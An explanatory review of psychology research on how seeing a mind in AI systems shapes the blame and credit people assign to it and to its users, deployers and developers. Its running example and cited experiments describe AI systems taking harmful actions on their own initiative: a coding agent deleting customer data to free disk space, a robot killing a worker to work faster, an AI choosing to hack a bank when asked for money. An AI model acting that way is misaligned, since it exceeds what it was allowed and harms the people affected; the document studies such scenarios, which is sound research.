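# How seeing a mind in AI affects the credit and blame it gets

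## What does it mean to see a mind in an AI, and to credit or blame it?

Mind attribution is the judgement that something has mental capacities, such as planning, understanding or feeling, whether or not it has them. People make this judgement about one another constantly, and also about animals, companies and machines. They also judge who deserves recognition for a good outcome (credit) and who is at fault for a bad one (blame). Among humans the two kinds of judgement are linked, since people blame a person partly for what that person wanted, knew or could have prevented. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, converse and carry out tasks on their own. This raises the question of whether the same link holds for software, and how it would affect the credit and blame given to the humans around it.

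Researchers can study what leads people to perceive consciousness in AI systems without settling whether any AI system is conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that science cannot currently answer that second question directly, because the available tests rest on rival theories.

We use one example throughout. An engineer goes home after setting to work a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits software and runs commands with little supervision. In one run, the agent finds the bug that keeps crashing a payment page and fixes it overnight. In another run, with the same instructions, it deletes a customer's data. The engineer who operates the agent is the user, the company that offers it as a product is the deployer, and the laboratory that built the underlying model is the developer. An observer might give the credit for the fix, or the blame for the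 deletion, to the agent, the user, the deployer, the developer, or several of them at once.

### Agency and experience

Most research on the subject takes its vocabulary from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers used online surveys to compare 13 characters, including an accountant, a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents saw two characters at a time and compared them on a five-point scale. From 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers averaged each character's ratings on each capacity, then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters.

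The capacities fell into two groups. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, decide, control oneself, remember and tell right from wrong. For pain, respondents judged which character was more capable of "experiencing physical or emotional pain", and for self-control, which was more capable of restraining its desires, emotions or impulses. As Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people placed the robot Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience at about the level of a dead person. Someone who sees the coding agent the same way thinks that it can work out a repair and hold back from a risky command, but that it feels nothing when the data disappears.

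Gray and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that both characters had caused a person's death, and to choose which one deserved punishment more. *Multiple Dimensions Shape Our Perception Of Mind*, a text adapted from Harvard University's news release, reports the researchers' interpretation that people assume whoever has agency knows right from wrong and so can fittingly be punished. But the link between agency and punishment is partly built into the measure, because the capacity to tell right from wrong was one of the items that made up agency, and among the strongest. A cleaner test would measure agency by planning and self-control alone, as Ladak and colleagues later did.

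Psychologists disagree about whether two dimensions are enough, and have since proposed schemes with one, three and five. The three-part version divides mental life into body, heart and mind, each of which contains some of what the 2007 study called agency and some of what it called experience. Doubts about the 2007 pattern are reasonable, because it rests on only 13 characters, and they differ so much (God, a frog, a fetus) that a few stark contrasts could produce much of it. Several capacities also tracked both dimensions about equally. A capacity's loading measures how closely it tracks a dimension, with 1 as the maximum. Hunger loaded .97 on experience and .15 on agency, while self-control loaded .18 on experience and .97 on agency. But consciousness loaded .71 on experience and .69 on agency, and thought loaded .68 and .73. So when a person calls a chatbot "conscious", or agrees that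 it "thinks", we can't tell from that alone which kind of mind they mean.

The distinction between agency and experience has held up reasonably well for AI. Ladak and colleagues cite a replication with robots, and the agency and experience items separated as expected in their own data on 14 AI systems. This support is modest because they measured each with only two items.

### The path from a bad outcome to blame

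A person can see agency in something without blaming it for anything. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe the steps between the two in their path model. An observer first detects that an event violated a norm, such as the loss of the customer's records. The observer then looks for an agent, meaning a person or group, who caused the event. An observer who finds none may feel angry, sad or worried, but has no one to blame. An observer who finds one next considers whether the agent caused the event intentionally, and the steps that follow depend on the answer.

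If the observer judges the act intentional, they next consider the agent's reasons. Suppose the log shows that the coding agent issued the delete command to free disk space so that the repair could finish. The observer will blame the agent only slightly if that reason justified the deletion, and most heavily if it did not.

If the observer judges the event unintentional, they no longer consider the agent's reasons, but whether it should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether it could have (capacity). Suppose instead that a clean-up script with a mistyped folder name deleted the records along with some temporary files. The agent will be blamed if it failed to make a backup that was both required and easy to make, but it will get little or no blame if the loss came from a disk failure that nobody could have stopped.

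Malle and colleagues hold that people generally test the criteria in this nested order, since it makes no sense to ask for somebody's reasons for an accident. They contrast this with accounts in which observers weigh everything at once. They also distinguish blame from anger and from judgements of wrongness. People can be angry at bad weather, and they may call an act wrong without explaining why. Blame is directed at a person, and whoever voices it owes others some grounds, typically facts about what that person caused, intended or could have prevented. The engineer who arrives in the morning and swears at the coding agent is certainly angry, but may not blame it.

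Several steps in this path depend on perceiving a mind. Causation does not, because a power cut can wipe a disk. But the observer has to decide whether the software counts as an agent at all, and can attribute intentions and reasons only to something they think has wants and beliefs. The unintentional branch also requires a mind. Being able to prevent a loss involves foreseeing it and holding back, which comes close to the planning and self-control items in the agency dimension, and an obligation presupposes someone who can understand it. Experience has no step of its own, but the next section covers experiments on whether perceived feeling adds to blame anyway.

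An observer who sees no mind in the coding agent can still blame the user, who granted permission to delete files, the deployer, who shipped the product without a confirmation step, or the developer. None of them wanted the data gone, so the observer would ask whether each had an obligation to prevent the loss and the capacity to do so. Seeing a mind in the agent could therefore add blame for the agent and also stop the observer from going on to consider the humans. Malle and colleagues wrote about human agents and did not make this prediction, but it follows from applying their steps to software.

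Some evidence does not fit this sequence. Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, examined causality, controllability and foreseeability as predictors of blame. The path model gives weight to prevention when harm is unintentional, as it is in negligence, but only ratings of causal impact predicted blame. People may already have fault in mind when they rate how far someone "caused" a harm, so their ratings of cause may reflect blame.

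### Why credit seems to ask for more

Malle and colleagues class praise with blame, as a judgement of an agent rather than of an event, but the path they describe leads only to blame. A similar path to credit is easy to construct when the good outcome is intentional: the payment page works, the coding agent caused that, it was working toward that end, and the end was good. Unintentional outcomes have no equivalent path to credit, because someone who does good by accident has usually just been lucky, while someone who does harm by accident may still be at fault for carelessness. If the crash had disappeared as a side effect of an unrelated update, few observers would praise whoever installed it.

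People also expect software to work, since that is what they asked and paid for. An outcome that meets a norm gives observers little reason to single anyone out, but one that breaks a norm gives them an immediate reason. To earn credit, someone has to exceed expectations, and the usual signs of that are effort, skill or a good motive.

Effort, skill and a good motive are each awkward to attribute to an AI. Effort matters because people tend to read it as a mark of value, but a program can work through the night without strain. Drawing on research into this "effort heuristic", Loakman and Lin (2026) note in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that making an activity easier lowers the perceived value of the skill it used to take. Skill is easier to see in a correct repair, yet observers may still withhold stronger praise, such as calling the AI creative. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 74% of the public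 respondents strongly denied that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of the academics and professionals who work on it. A good motive requires the ability to care how things turn out, which is closer to experience than to agency. If this reasoning is right, credit depends on the capacities that people are slowest to see in machines, and people could find it acceptable to blame an AI but odd to thank it. This is an argument from how the two judgements work, and only experiments that compare successes and failures directly can test it.

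### Cause, fault and liability

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being a morally responsible agent at all, being a responsible sort of person, having a duty, and being accountable for something, which makes one eligible for praise or blame. In everyday speech, the word can also mean simply that something caused an outcome, as when a worn cable is responsible for a fire.

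In the overnight case, the coding agent is causally responsible for the deletion because it ran the command, but that doesn't imply fault. Blaming the agent means holding that it failed to act as it should and could have. Legal liability is a duty in law to compensate for a loss or otherwise answer for it. It can fall on a party whom nobody blames, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake. Observers may also blame the coding agent, but it has no money and no standing in court, so any compensation has to come from a person or a company.

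If researchers ask only who is "responsible" in a questionnaire, one respondent may therefore judge who caused the outcome, another may judge who was at fault, and a third may guess whom the law would hold responsible.

### Two ways of dividing the blame

The same opinion can also look different depending on the response format. In a fixed-share rating, respondents split 100% of the responsibility among the parties, so giving more to one means giving less to another. In an independent rating, respondents rate each party on its own scale, so they can blame everyone heavily.

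An invented observer reads two accounts of the deletion, and the second makes the coding agent sound much more capable of thought. The observer's view of the humans does not change. The deployer and the developer count together as "the companies" to simplify the arithmetic. For the fixed shares, the observer is assumed to divide the 100% in proportion to the blame they feel toward each party.

| Party | First account, independent (0–100) | First account, fixed share | Second account, independent (0–100) | Second account, fixed share |
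|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 20 | 10% | 70 | 28% |
| User | 90 | 45% | 90 | 36% |
| The companies | 90 | 45% | 90 | 36% |

On the independent scales, the agent's blame rises by 50 points and everyone else's stays the same. On the fixed-share measure, the user and the companies each drop nine percentage points, but only because the shares must add up to a fixed total. A researcher who concluded from this drop that an AI that seems to have a mind reduces the blame on humans would be wrong about this observer.

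Fixed shares also hide how much blame there is in total. A mild observer who feels 10, 45 and 45 points of blame gives the same percentages as the severe one in the first account. Independent ratings have a different weakness, which is that they don't require a choice between parties, though someone often has to make one. A firm with one complaint to file, for example, must decide where to send it.

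*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a third format, in which participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. Our invented observer would rank the coding agent last both times, so a jump of 50 points would not show in the ranking. The observer would also have to rank the user above or below the companies, despite holding them equally responsible.

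### How much mind people see in current systems

The widest comparison across kinds of AI comes from Ladak and colleagues, who recruited 975 US residents online. Each participant saw the name, a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 entities, drawn at random from a list of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. Among the AI systems, average ratings for agency ran from about 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to about 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. The AI systems' ratings for experience were lower and varied less, from about 5 for a Roomba vacuum to 17 for Jennie. Within the study's precision, participants rated ChatGPT no higher than a rock on capacity for pleasure and pain.

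AgentGPT was the system on the list most like a coding agent. Participants read that it breaks instructions into subtasks and carries them out autonomously, and they rated its agency above ChatGPT's and about equal to a chicken's. People who work with such a system every day might rate it differently, because these participants judged short descriptions and many of the systems were unfamiliar to them.

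In the same study, participants separately rated how far each entity would deserve to be held morally responsible for a negative outcome, which is close to a rating of blame. The study's "moral agency" score combined this with a rating of how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, while Cicero, which ranked first in perceived agency, scored near the bottom of the AI systems. Perceived mind is evidently not the only influence on these scores, and participants may have been thinking of the damage a car can do. The study had no corresponding item for praise.

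Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported on the first waves of a nationally representative series of US surveys. In 2023, one in five people thought that at least some existing AI systems were sentient, defined for respondents as able to have positive and negative experiences. About one in ten thought ChatGPT was sentient. People saw more of a mind in AI than they had in 2021, and the Sentience Institute, the research organisation that runs the series, highlighted the belief that current systems can think analytically.

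The newest survey wave dates from November 2026 and covers 1,344 adults. According to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 17% now think that some current AI systems are sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, a difference within the margin of error. The belief that AI has emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but has since returned to its 2021 level, even though far more people now use AI. Exposure to capable AI has evidently not persuaded the public that it feels anything. This decline concerns beliefs about experience, however, and does not show how views of AI's planning and reasoning changed over the same years.

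Loakman and Lin found firmer resistance. Roughly half of their respondents, practitioners and public alike, strongly rejected the idea that AI is or will become capable of thought or consciousness. They gathered their 288 usable responses in 2025 through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, mostly from Europeans, so the figure does not describe any national population. It is still consistent with the other surveys, in which most people see little feeling in AI and a minority sees some. Averages conceal that minority, because a mean experience score of 10 could come from everyone answering 10, or from one respondent in ten answering 100 and the rest answering zero. In the second case, some respondents would have very definite views about whether the coding agent meant it.

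### What makes a system seem more mindful

Designers can add humanlike cues such as names, voices, faces, conversational turn-taking, emotional language and first-person self-reference (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). Fluent language may be a powerful cue even without the others, because until recently nearly all long prose that suited its context came from people, and readers habitually take such prose as a sign of beliefs and intentions. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this habit, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and suggest that knowing one is dealing with a computer may not be enough to stop it. Grammar may also contribute, since a sentence such as "the agent deleted the data" puts the software in the position normally used for a doer.

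Much of this humanlike behaviour appears in ordinary output, without a persona or avatar. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) identified 17 types of it in 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection of conversations and in replies to 100 prompts written to draw it out. Several types could appear in a coding agent's morning report. The researchers coded "I made several changes to" as decision-making, "I apologize for the confusion" as social etiquette, and even the disclaimer "As an AI language model, I cannot" as a claim about autonomy. They say they interpreted the responses generously. They recorded which cues occur but did not test whether these cues lead readers to see more mind in the AI.

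Ladak and colleagues review earlier studies in which people saw more mind in a robot when the face on its screen was more humanlike, and rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing just three short prompts with its answers. Jennie's lead in perceived experience fits this pattern, since the robot puppy looks lifelike and is designed to keep people company, but a comparison between whole products cannot isolate the effect of either feature.

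Describing a system in humanlike words appears to have much less effect than giving it humanlike behaviour. Hou and colleagues had 718 US participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that differed only in wording. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. When the researchers pooled the two technologies, nearly all the opinions they measured, including who is responsible for harm, did not differ meaningfully between versions. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive about whether the wording affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI and to its user.

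That null result calls for caution because Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI, such as whether humans might lose control of it, and did not ask how much mind participants saw in the systems. They also measured responsibility with the forced ranking, which can miss large shifts. To check that a single session can change minds at all, they had a separate group of 97 people read alarming articles about AI. This group's views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing changed, but its rankings of the user and of the developer or deployer barely moved. An experiment with videos, discussed with the evidence on human oversight, did change what people believe about language models.

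## Does seeing a mind in an AI make people blame it more?

People who see more of a mind in an AI usually blame it somewhat more when it does harm, though they still blame the humans around it far more. In an early study, *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018), participants who saw more mind in an AI also judged its action more wrong and more intentional. This is a correlation, so seeing a mind may have led people to judge the AI more harshly, judging it harshly may have led them to see a mind, or something else in the story may have caused both.

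To test whether seeing a mind in an AI makes people blame it more, a researcher has to change how much mind they see in it while keeping the harm the same. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, did this in two experiments after a correlational study. All three studies used written stories and online participants, who answered in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

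### From a correlation to an experiment

In the correlational study, each of 180 participants read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one, an AI that organises photographs returns pictures of a user's African American friends when he searches for gorillas. In another, an AI puts high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, and in a third, an AI shows violent videos to children. Participants rated the AI from 1 to 7 on three agency items (awareness of what is happening around it, planning and intentional decisions) and two experience items (emotions and personality). They also divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

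On average, participants assigned 7.8% of the blame to the AI, 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company and 16.9% to the government. They saw little mind in the AI, with mean ratings of 2.5 for agency and 1.6 for experience, but those who saw more gave it a larger share of the blame (correlations of .36 for agency and .39 for experience). Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more blame for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. The programmer's and government's shares were not reliably related to perceived mind.

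Joo then used the vaccine story and another about an AI that censors important news, and gave the AI a human profile in one version of each. Some of the 163 participants read that the vaccine AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking, owned a dog and loved Star Wars above all other films. Others read the same story about an unnamed AI program. The profile raised perceived mind from 2.31 to 3.03 on the seven-point scale. This time participants rated each party's fault separately, and their average rating of the AI's fault rose from 2.36 to 3.03.

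In those stories the AI was the only party with an explicit role, so its extra blame might have come simply from attention. The third study dealt with this by describing what everyone had done. Its 101 participants read about a video company whose AI showed violent clips to a three-year-old, and both versions explained the parts played by the company, the programmer and the team managing the AI. One version added that the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar, had awareness of its situation and could make intentional decisions. Participants again divided 100% of the responsibility. The two experiments produced these averages:

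| Party judged | Fault without profile (1–7) | Fault with profile (1–7) | Share without profile | Share with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | not included | not included | 31.0% | 30.1% |

The AI's higher fault rating in the vaccine and censorship stories is reasonably clear. Its p-value was .02, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up in about 2 of 100 such experiments if the profile had no effect. The evidence from the video study is weaker. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and got p-values of .04 for the AI and .045 for the company. The more usual two-tailed tests would double these to about .08 and .09, above the customary cut-off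 of .05. A one-tailed test is defensible for the AI, since Joo predicted that its blame would rise. It is harder to defend for the company, because Joo predicted that some other party would lose blame without specifying which, although the correlational study had already suggested it would be the company.

The company's share of the blame fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total. When they could rate everyone freely, the company's fault rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Part of the fall in the video study, but probably not all of it, therefore happened because a larger share for the AI left less for the others. If the AI's extra share had come from the other parties in proportion to their shares, the company would have dropped only to about 28%. It dropped five points further, and most of those points went to the programmer, who is also human. With about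 50 people per version, a shift of that size could easily be chance. Joo interprets the pattern as an early indication of "moral scapegoating" and cautions that it depends on how researchers measure blame.

### Was it the perceived mind?

Because participants were randomly assigned, we can conclude that the profile itself raised blame. But besides raising perceived mind, the name, age, sex and dog made the software easier to picture and gave participants a single character to blame. Joo checked three other explanations and found that the profile did not change how much participants liked, trusted or felt threatened by the AI. Joo did not report whether the rise in perceived mind statistically accounted for the rise in blame.

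Another problem is that Tony's description stated outright that the AI was aware and could make intentional decisions, which closely matches two of the items that measured perceived mind. Intention is also one of the main grounds for blame in Malle and colleagues' path model, so participants may simply have reasoned from what they were told. Because the profile raised agency and experience together, we cannot tell from the experiment which of them mattered.

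In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short stories about accidents and varied only whether each called the device involved an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, the device moves a metal rod along a production line and impales a worker's shoulder. Each of 145 participants read eight stories. Calling the device a robot raised its perceived agency by 0.27 points and the blame it received by 0.29, both on seven-point scales. Blame for the manager in charge of safety did not change. A repeat with 143 people gave similar increases of 0.30 and 0.35.

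Perceived agency statistically accounted for about half of the label's effect on blame in each experiment. That may be an overestimate, because the questions overlapped. The agency score included whether the robot could influence outcomes, and the blame score included whether it caused the accident. The word "autonomous" may also have affected blame directly, if people blame a system more for acting freely than for thinking. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for instance, 20% of participants' explanations mentioned autonomy.

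In their third experiment, Dawtry and Callan gave 282 people one of two descriptions of an armed military robot. The descriptions differed in the quality of the robot's senses, its ability to recognise people and plan routes, and its level of human oversight. Participants then read that it had fired its machine gun during a raid, in unclear circumstances, and that a civilian girl had died. They rated the more sophisticated robot higher on agency (4.24 versus 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 versus 2.95). Blame for the commanding officer was 5.0 in both cases, and blame for the operator was almost the same.

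### What the AI knew

Agency covers many abilities, and some matter more to blame than others. In criminal law, guilt usually requires a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that an act will do harm. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, applied this idea to a robot. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who managed a farm's potato fields and used a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half the versions many local people fell ill, and in the other half heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

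Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. It explained about 22% of the variation that the other factors left over, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent. Participants were roughly as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human or the company did. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean this only loosely, so they also offered weaker wordings, such as "had information" or the word "knew" in scare quotes. Participants did not favour these for the robot. Even so, they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in most versions.

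In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), the same researchers then varied what the robot could understand. All 347 participants read that Jarvis was aware of a 20% chance of polluting the water and used the fertiliser anyway. The simplest version of the robot had concepts for potatoes and dollars, but none for pollution or human health. A more capable version had those concepts, could hold a conversation and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions. For example, it had learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery.

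Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less willing to say that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. The quasi-emotions made no difference to either judgement. Kneer and Stuart conclude that what matters is the ability to model human minds. However, the simplest robot also lacked the other two robots' language and concepts of pollution and health, so any of these differences could have produced the result. For instance, a robot that can calculate a risk of pollution without understanding what pollution does to people does not, in the ordinary sense, know that it is endangering anyone.

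If this carries over to the overnight deletion, the coding agent's log should affect blame more than its name does. A log line showing that the agent had identified the folder as customer records would give observers a reason to blame it that a human profile would not.

### Agency or experience?

The robot experiments so far suggest that blame depends on agency, or on the knowledge that comes with it. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In the first of their three experiments, 276 US participants read about George, an intelligent factory robot that crushes a worker. In one version, George had learned that it could work faster without her and struck her intentionally. In another, it malfunctioned and failed to recognise her. A control version gave no cause. Blame for the robot averaged 4.35 out of 7 in the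 intentional version and 2.93 in the accidental one, while blame for the company and the developers did not differ reliably between versions.

People who read the intentional version also rated George higher than those who read the accidental one on both agency (5.53 versus 4.76) and experience (2.65 versus 1.82). Only experience statistically explained part of the rise in blame. The wording may have contributed, because only the intentional version said it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which invites readers to consider whether it has feelings. But that sentence can't be the whole explanation, because Sullivan and Fosso Wamba left it out of their second experiment, in which the robot only cut Lucy's finger, and again experience explained part of the effect and agency did not.

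A live experiment further complicates the answer. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 Japanese adults in their twenties play a game for money against a human, a small humanoid robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose whether to ask for more money or give way. If only one asked, that player received 100 yen and the other received 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither received anything. The partners' choices followed a random order. The researchers had falsely told participants that previous players averaged 500 yen, so everyone earned less than they expected and nobody could be sure whose play was at fault.

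Participants who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible relative to themselves (correlation of −.43), while those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible (correlation of .34). Neither correlation was reliable for the computer. Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants who thought the robot capable concluded that they must have caused the poor result themselves. An engineer who cannot tell whether a vague instruction or the coding agent's mistake led to the deletion might reason the same way.

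| Study | What counted as agency | Agency and blame | Experience and blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, correlational study | Awareness, planning, intentional decisions | Weak positive link | Stronger positive link |
| Dawtry and Callan | Self-control, influence over outcomes and similar abilities | Positive link | No link once agency is taken into account |
| Kneer and Stuart | Described abilities, including modelling human minds | More blame for the more capable robots | No change from adding quasi-emotions |
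| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba | Memory, recognition, reasoning, communication | Did not explain the rise in blame | Explained part of it |
| Kawai and colleagues, robot partner | Planning, thought, memory, self-control and related abilities | Negative link with responsibility | Positive link with responsibility |

Some of this disagreement comes from the measures. Hardly anyone in Dawtry and Callan's experiment thought that the machines or robots felt anything, so ratings of feeling varied too little to predict much. In Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's study, every version of the story described George as highly intelligent and able to learn and to recognise faces and voices, so the agency items partly tested whether participants had read the description. A robot can also remember and communicate well but lack self-restraint, the part of agency most relevant to blame.

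The studies also measured blame differently. Dawtry and Callan combined causing the accident, moral responsibility and blameworthiness, while Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's main score included moral condemnation and deserving punishment. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba argue that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer or feel shame. If participants agree, experience should matter more when the questions ask about punishment. Joo suggests experience could also matter because an agent may need feelings to appreciate what its actions do to others. Kneer and Stuart's work on quasi-emotions is evidence against that idea, although "distress" over a low battery is very different from sympathy.

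Agency may affect blame at two steps, which would reconcile the negative link in the game with the other results. When the cause of a failure is unclear, people may think a capable AI is less likely to have caused it. Once they accept that the AI caused the harm, they may think a more capable AI was better able to foresee and prevent it. Almost all the story experiments state what the AI did, so they test only the second step, where agency would increase blame. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies varied both agency and how clear the cause was.

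Agency and experience may also be less distinct than the comparison assumes. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, found a correlation of .85 between the two when participants rated robots in videos. People who rated a robot higher on one usually rated it higher on the other, and when two measures overlap this much, small differences in wording can change the result of a statistical comparison between them.

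### Can harm or surprise make people see a mind?

The effect could also run the other way, with people seeing more mind in something because it was involved in a wrong. The best-known evidence is about victims. In four experiments, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013, *The Harm-Made Mind*) found that people saw more mind in a permanently unconscious patient, a robot or a corpse after observing someone harm it intentionally. In one story, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, a nurse deliberately unplugs a patient's food supply. Participants attributed more mind to this patient than to one whose nurse did her job. The proposed explanation is that people expect a wrong to involve both a mind that intends it and a mind that suffers from it, so they infer whichever is missing.

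In a fifth experiment, the victims were already conscious, and people instead attributed less mind to them after the harm. People can also see more mind in a robot after imagining someone treating it kindly, according to a study cited in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025).

Ward and colleagues studied victims, but the coding agent in our example is the culprit. If people supply the missing mind for culprits as well as victims, seeing a harmed customer might lead them to think the software has a mind and intended the harm. Küster and Swiderska (2020) point out in *Seeing the mind of robots* that research on dehumanisation suggests people may instead deny humanness to those who act with malice.

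Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's participants saw more mind in George when it killed Lucy on purpose. Her death cannot explain the difference, because she died in every version. The versions differed in how they described the robot's intentions, and describing it as acting on purpose is already a statement about its mind, so the result is weaker support for the reverse path than it appears. Their third experiment does suggest that the victim has some influence, because intentional harm to a company did not increase the mind people saw in the AI.

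Stuart and Kneer varied the harm, and their result goes against the reverse path. When the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did, and they also tended to rate its knowledge lower. The researchers favor the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it, and so makes them reluctant to treat the robot as guilty. The differences were borderline (p-values of .047 for blame and .053 for knowledge), and the effect on blame did not recur in the experiment with three levels of robot.

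The strongest evidence against the reverse path, from blame to perceived agency, comes from Dawtry and Callan's military experiment. Participants rated the robot's agency before they learned that anyone had died, so a wish to blame it cannot have raised those ratings. Agency still correlated with blame at .39. Dawtry and Callan did not test the reverse path in their accident stories, where participants gave both ratings after reading about the injury. Some of the link there could therefore come from people who first decided that the robot was at fault and then rated its agency higher as a result.

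Surprise is harder to rule out, because Sullivan and Fosso Wamba cite earlier work in which people saw more mind in computers that behaved unexpectedly. In a similar test, Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at simple tasks. In one version, the robot drops a toy giraffe on the way to a box, which looks like a lack of ability. In the other, it grasps the giraffe properly and then throws it away, which looks like a lack of effort. Throwing the toy away raised ratings of the robot's agency from 2.12 to 2.80 and blame from 1.55 to 2.04 on five-point scales.

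Participants also found the throwing robot less predictable. Adjusting for this removed the difference in blame and reduced, but did not remove, the difference in agency. Participants rated everything at the same time, so the adjustment cannot establish that surprise came first. Surprise is still another possible explanation for the correlation in Joo's first study. People who found the AI's behaviour most shocking may have seen more mind in it and blamed it more, without either judgement leading to the other. The correlation remained after adjusting for perceived harm, disgust and familiarity with AI, but the study did not measure surprise.

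### How large and how secure is the effect?

In both of Joo's experiments and the military robot experiment, the description that suggested more mind raised blame of the AI by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If we paired people at random, one from each group, the person who read about the more mindful AI would blame it more in roughly 60 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the description had no effect. Changing only the label from "machine" to "autonomous robot" moved blame by about 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale.

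Blame for the AI started low, and even with the human profile or the advanced abilities, its average stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Joo's participants rated the programmer's fault about twice as high as the AI's. The largest effects come from telling people what the AI knew or intended, which changes their reasons for blaming it as well as their general impression that it has a mind.

We can be fairly confident that people blame an AI more when a description makes it seem more capable of thought, because different research groups have found this using different stories and manipulations. The size of the effect is less certain. Small experiments tend to overestimate effects because only their larger estimates reach statistical significance, and the result of Joo's video study was not significant on the usual test. The estimates also come from stories about robots and decision-making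 software, so the effect may be larger or smaller for the chatbots and coding agents that people use now.

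## Is it perceived mind or perceived autonomy that matters?

People might blame an AI because it seemed free to choose what it did, whatever they think of its inner life. Perceived autonomy is how far a system seems to choose its own goals, or its own means of reaching them. A clerk who carries out a manager's harmful order gets less blame than one who does the same thing on their own initiative, though both have the same kind of mind. If people judge software similarly, they should blame the coding agent little when the user told it to delete the customer's records, and much more when the user asked only for free disk space and the agent chose to delete the records.

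Two recent sets of experiments support this account, one with stories about a bank hack and one with stories about lending errors. Both provide weaker evidence against a role for perceived mind than they first appear to.

### When the AI chooses the means

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five experiments with online participants from Britain and the United States. In every story participants read, someone hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after a user, Henry Brown, interacts with an AI. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. They also rated how much each party caused the losses and could foresee them.

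In the first experiment, Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to break into the bank. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than Henry (78 versus 45), whereas in Joo's stories the humans got most of the blame. Carro and Lagnado then gave about 160 people one of three versions:

| Version | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Foresight: AI | Foresight: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
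| User orders the hack | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| AI sets the goal and chooses the hack | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

Choosing the means raised the AI's blame by 27 points, or nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation. That is more than twice the effect of Joo's human profile or of describing a more advanced military robot. But the comparison unfairly favours autonomy, because the two versions of the hack differ in more than the AI's freedom. Henry is called a "malicious user" only when he orders the crime. Participants also saw the AI as having more foresight when it picked the method, presumably because whoever devises a plan knows what it involves. And when the AI chose the hack, participants also read that it "took the initiative", analysed its options and decided. Those phrases describe thinking, so the freer AI may also have seemed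 to have more of a mind, which Carro and Lagnado did not measure.

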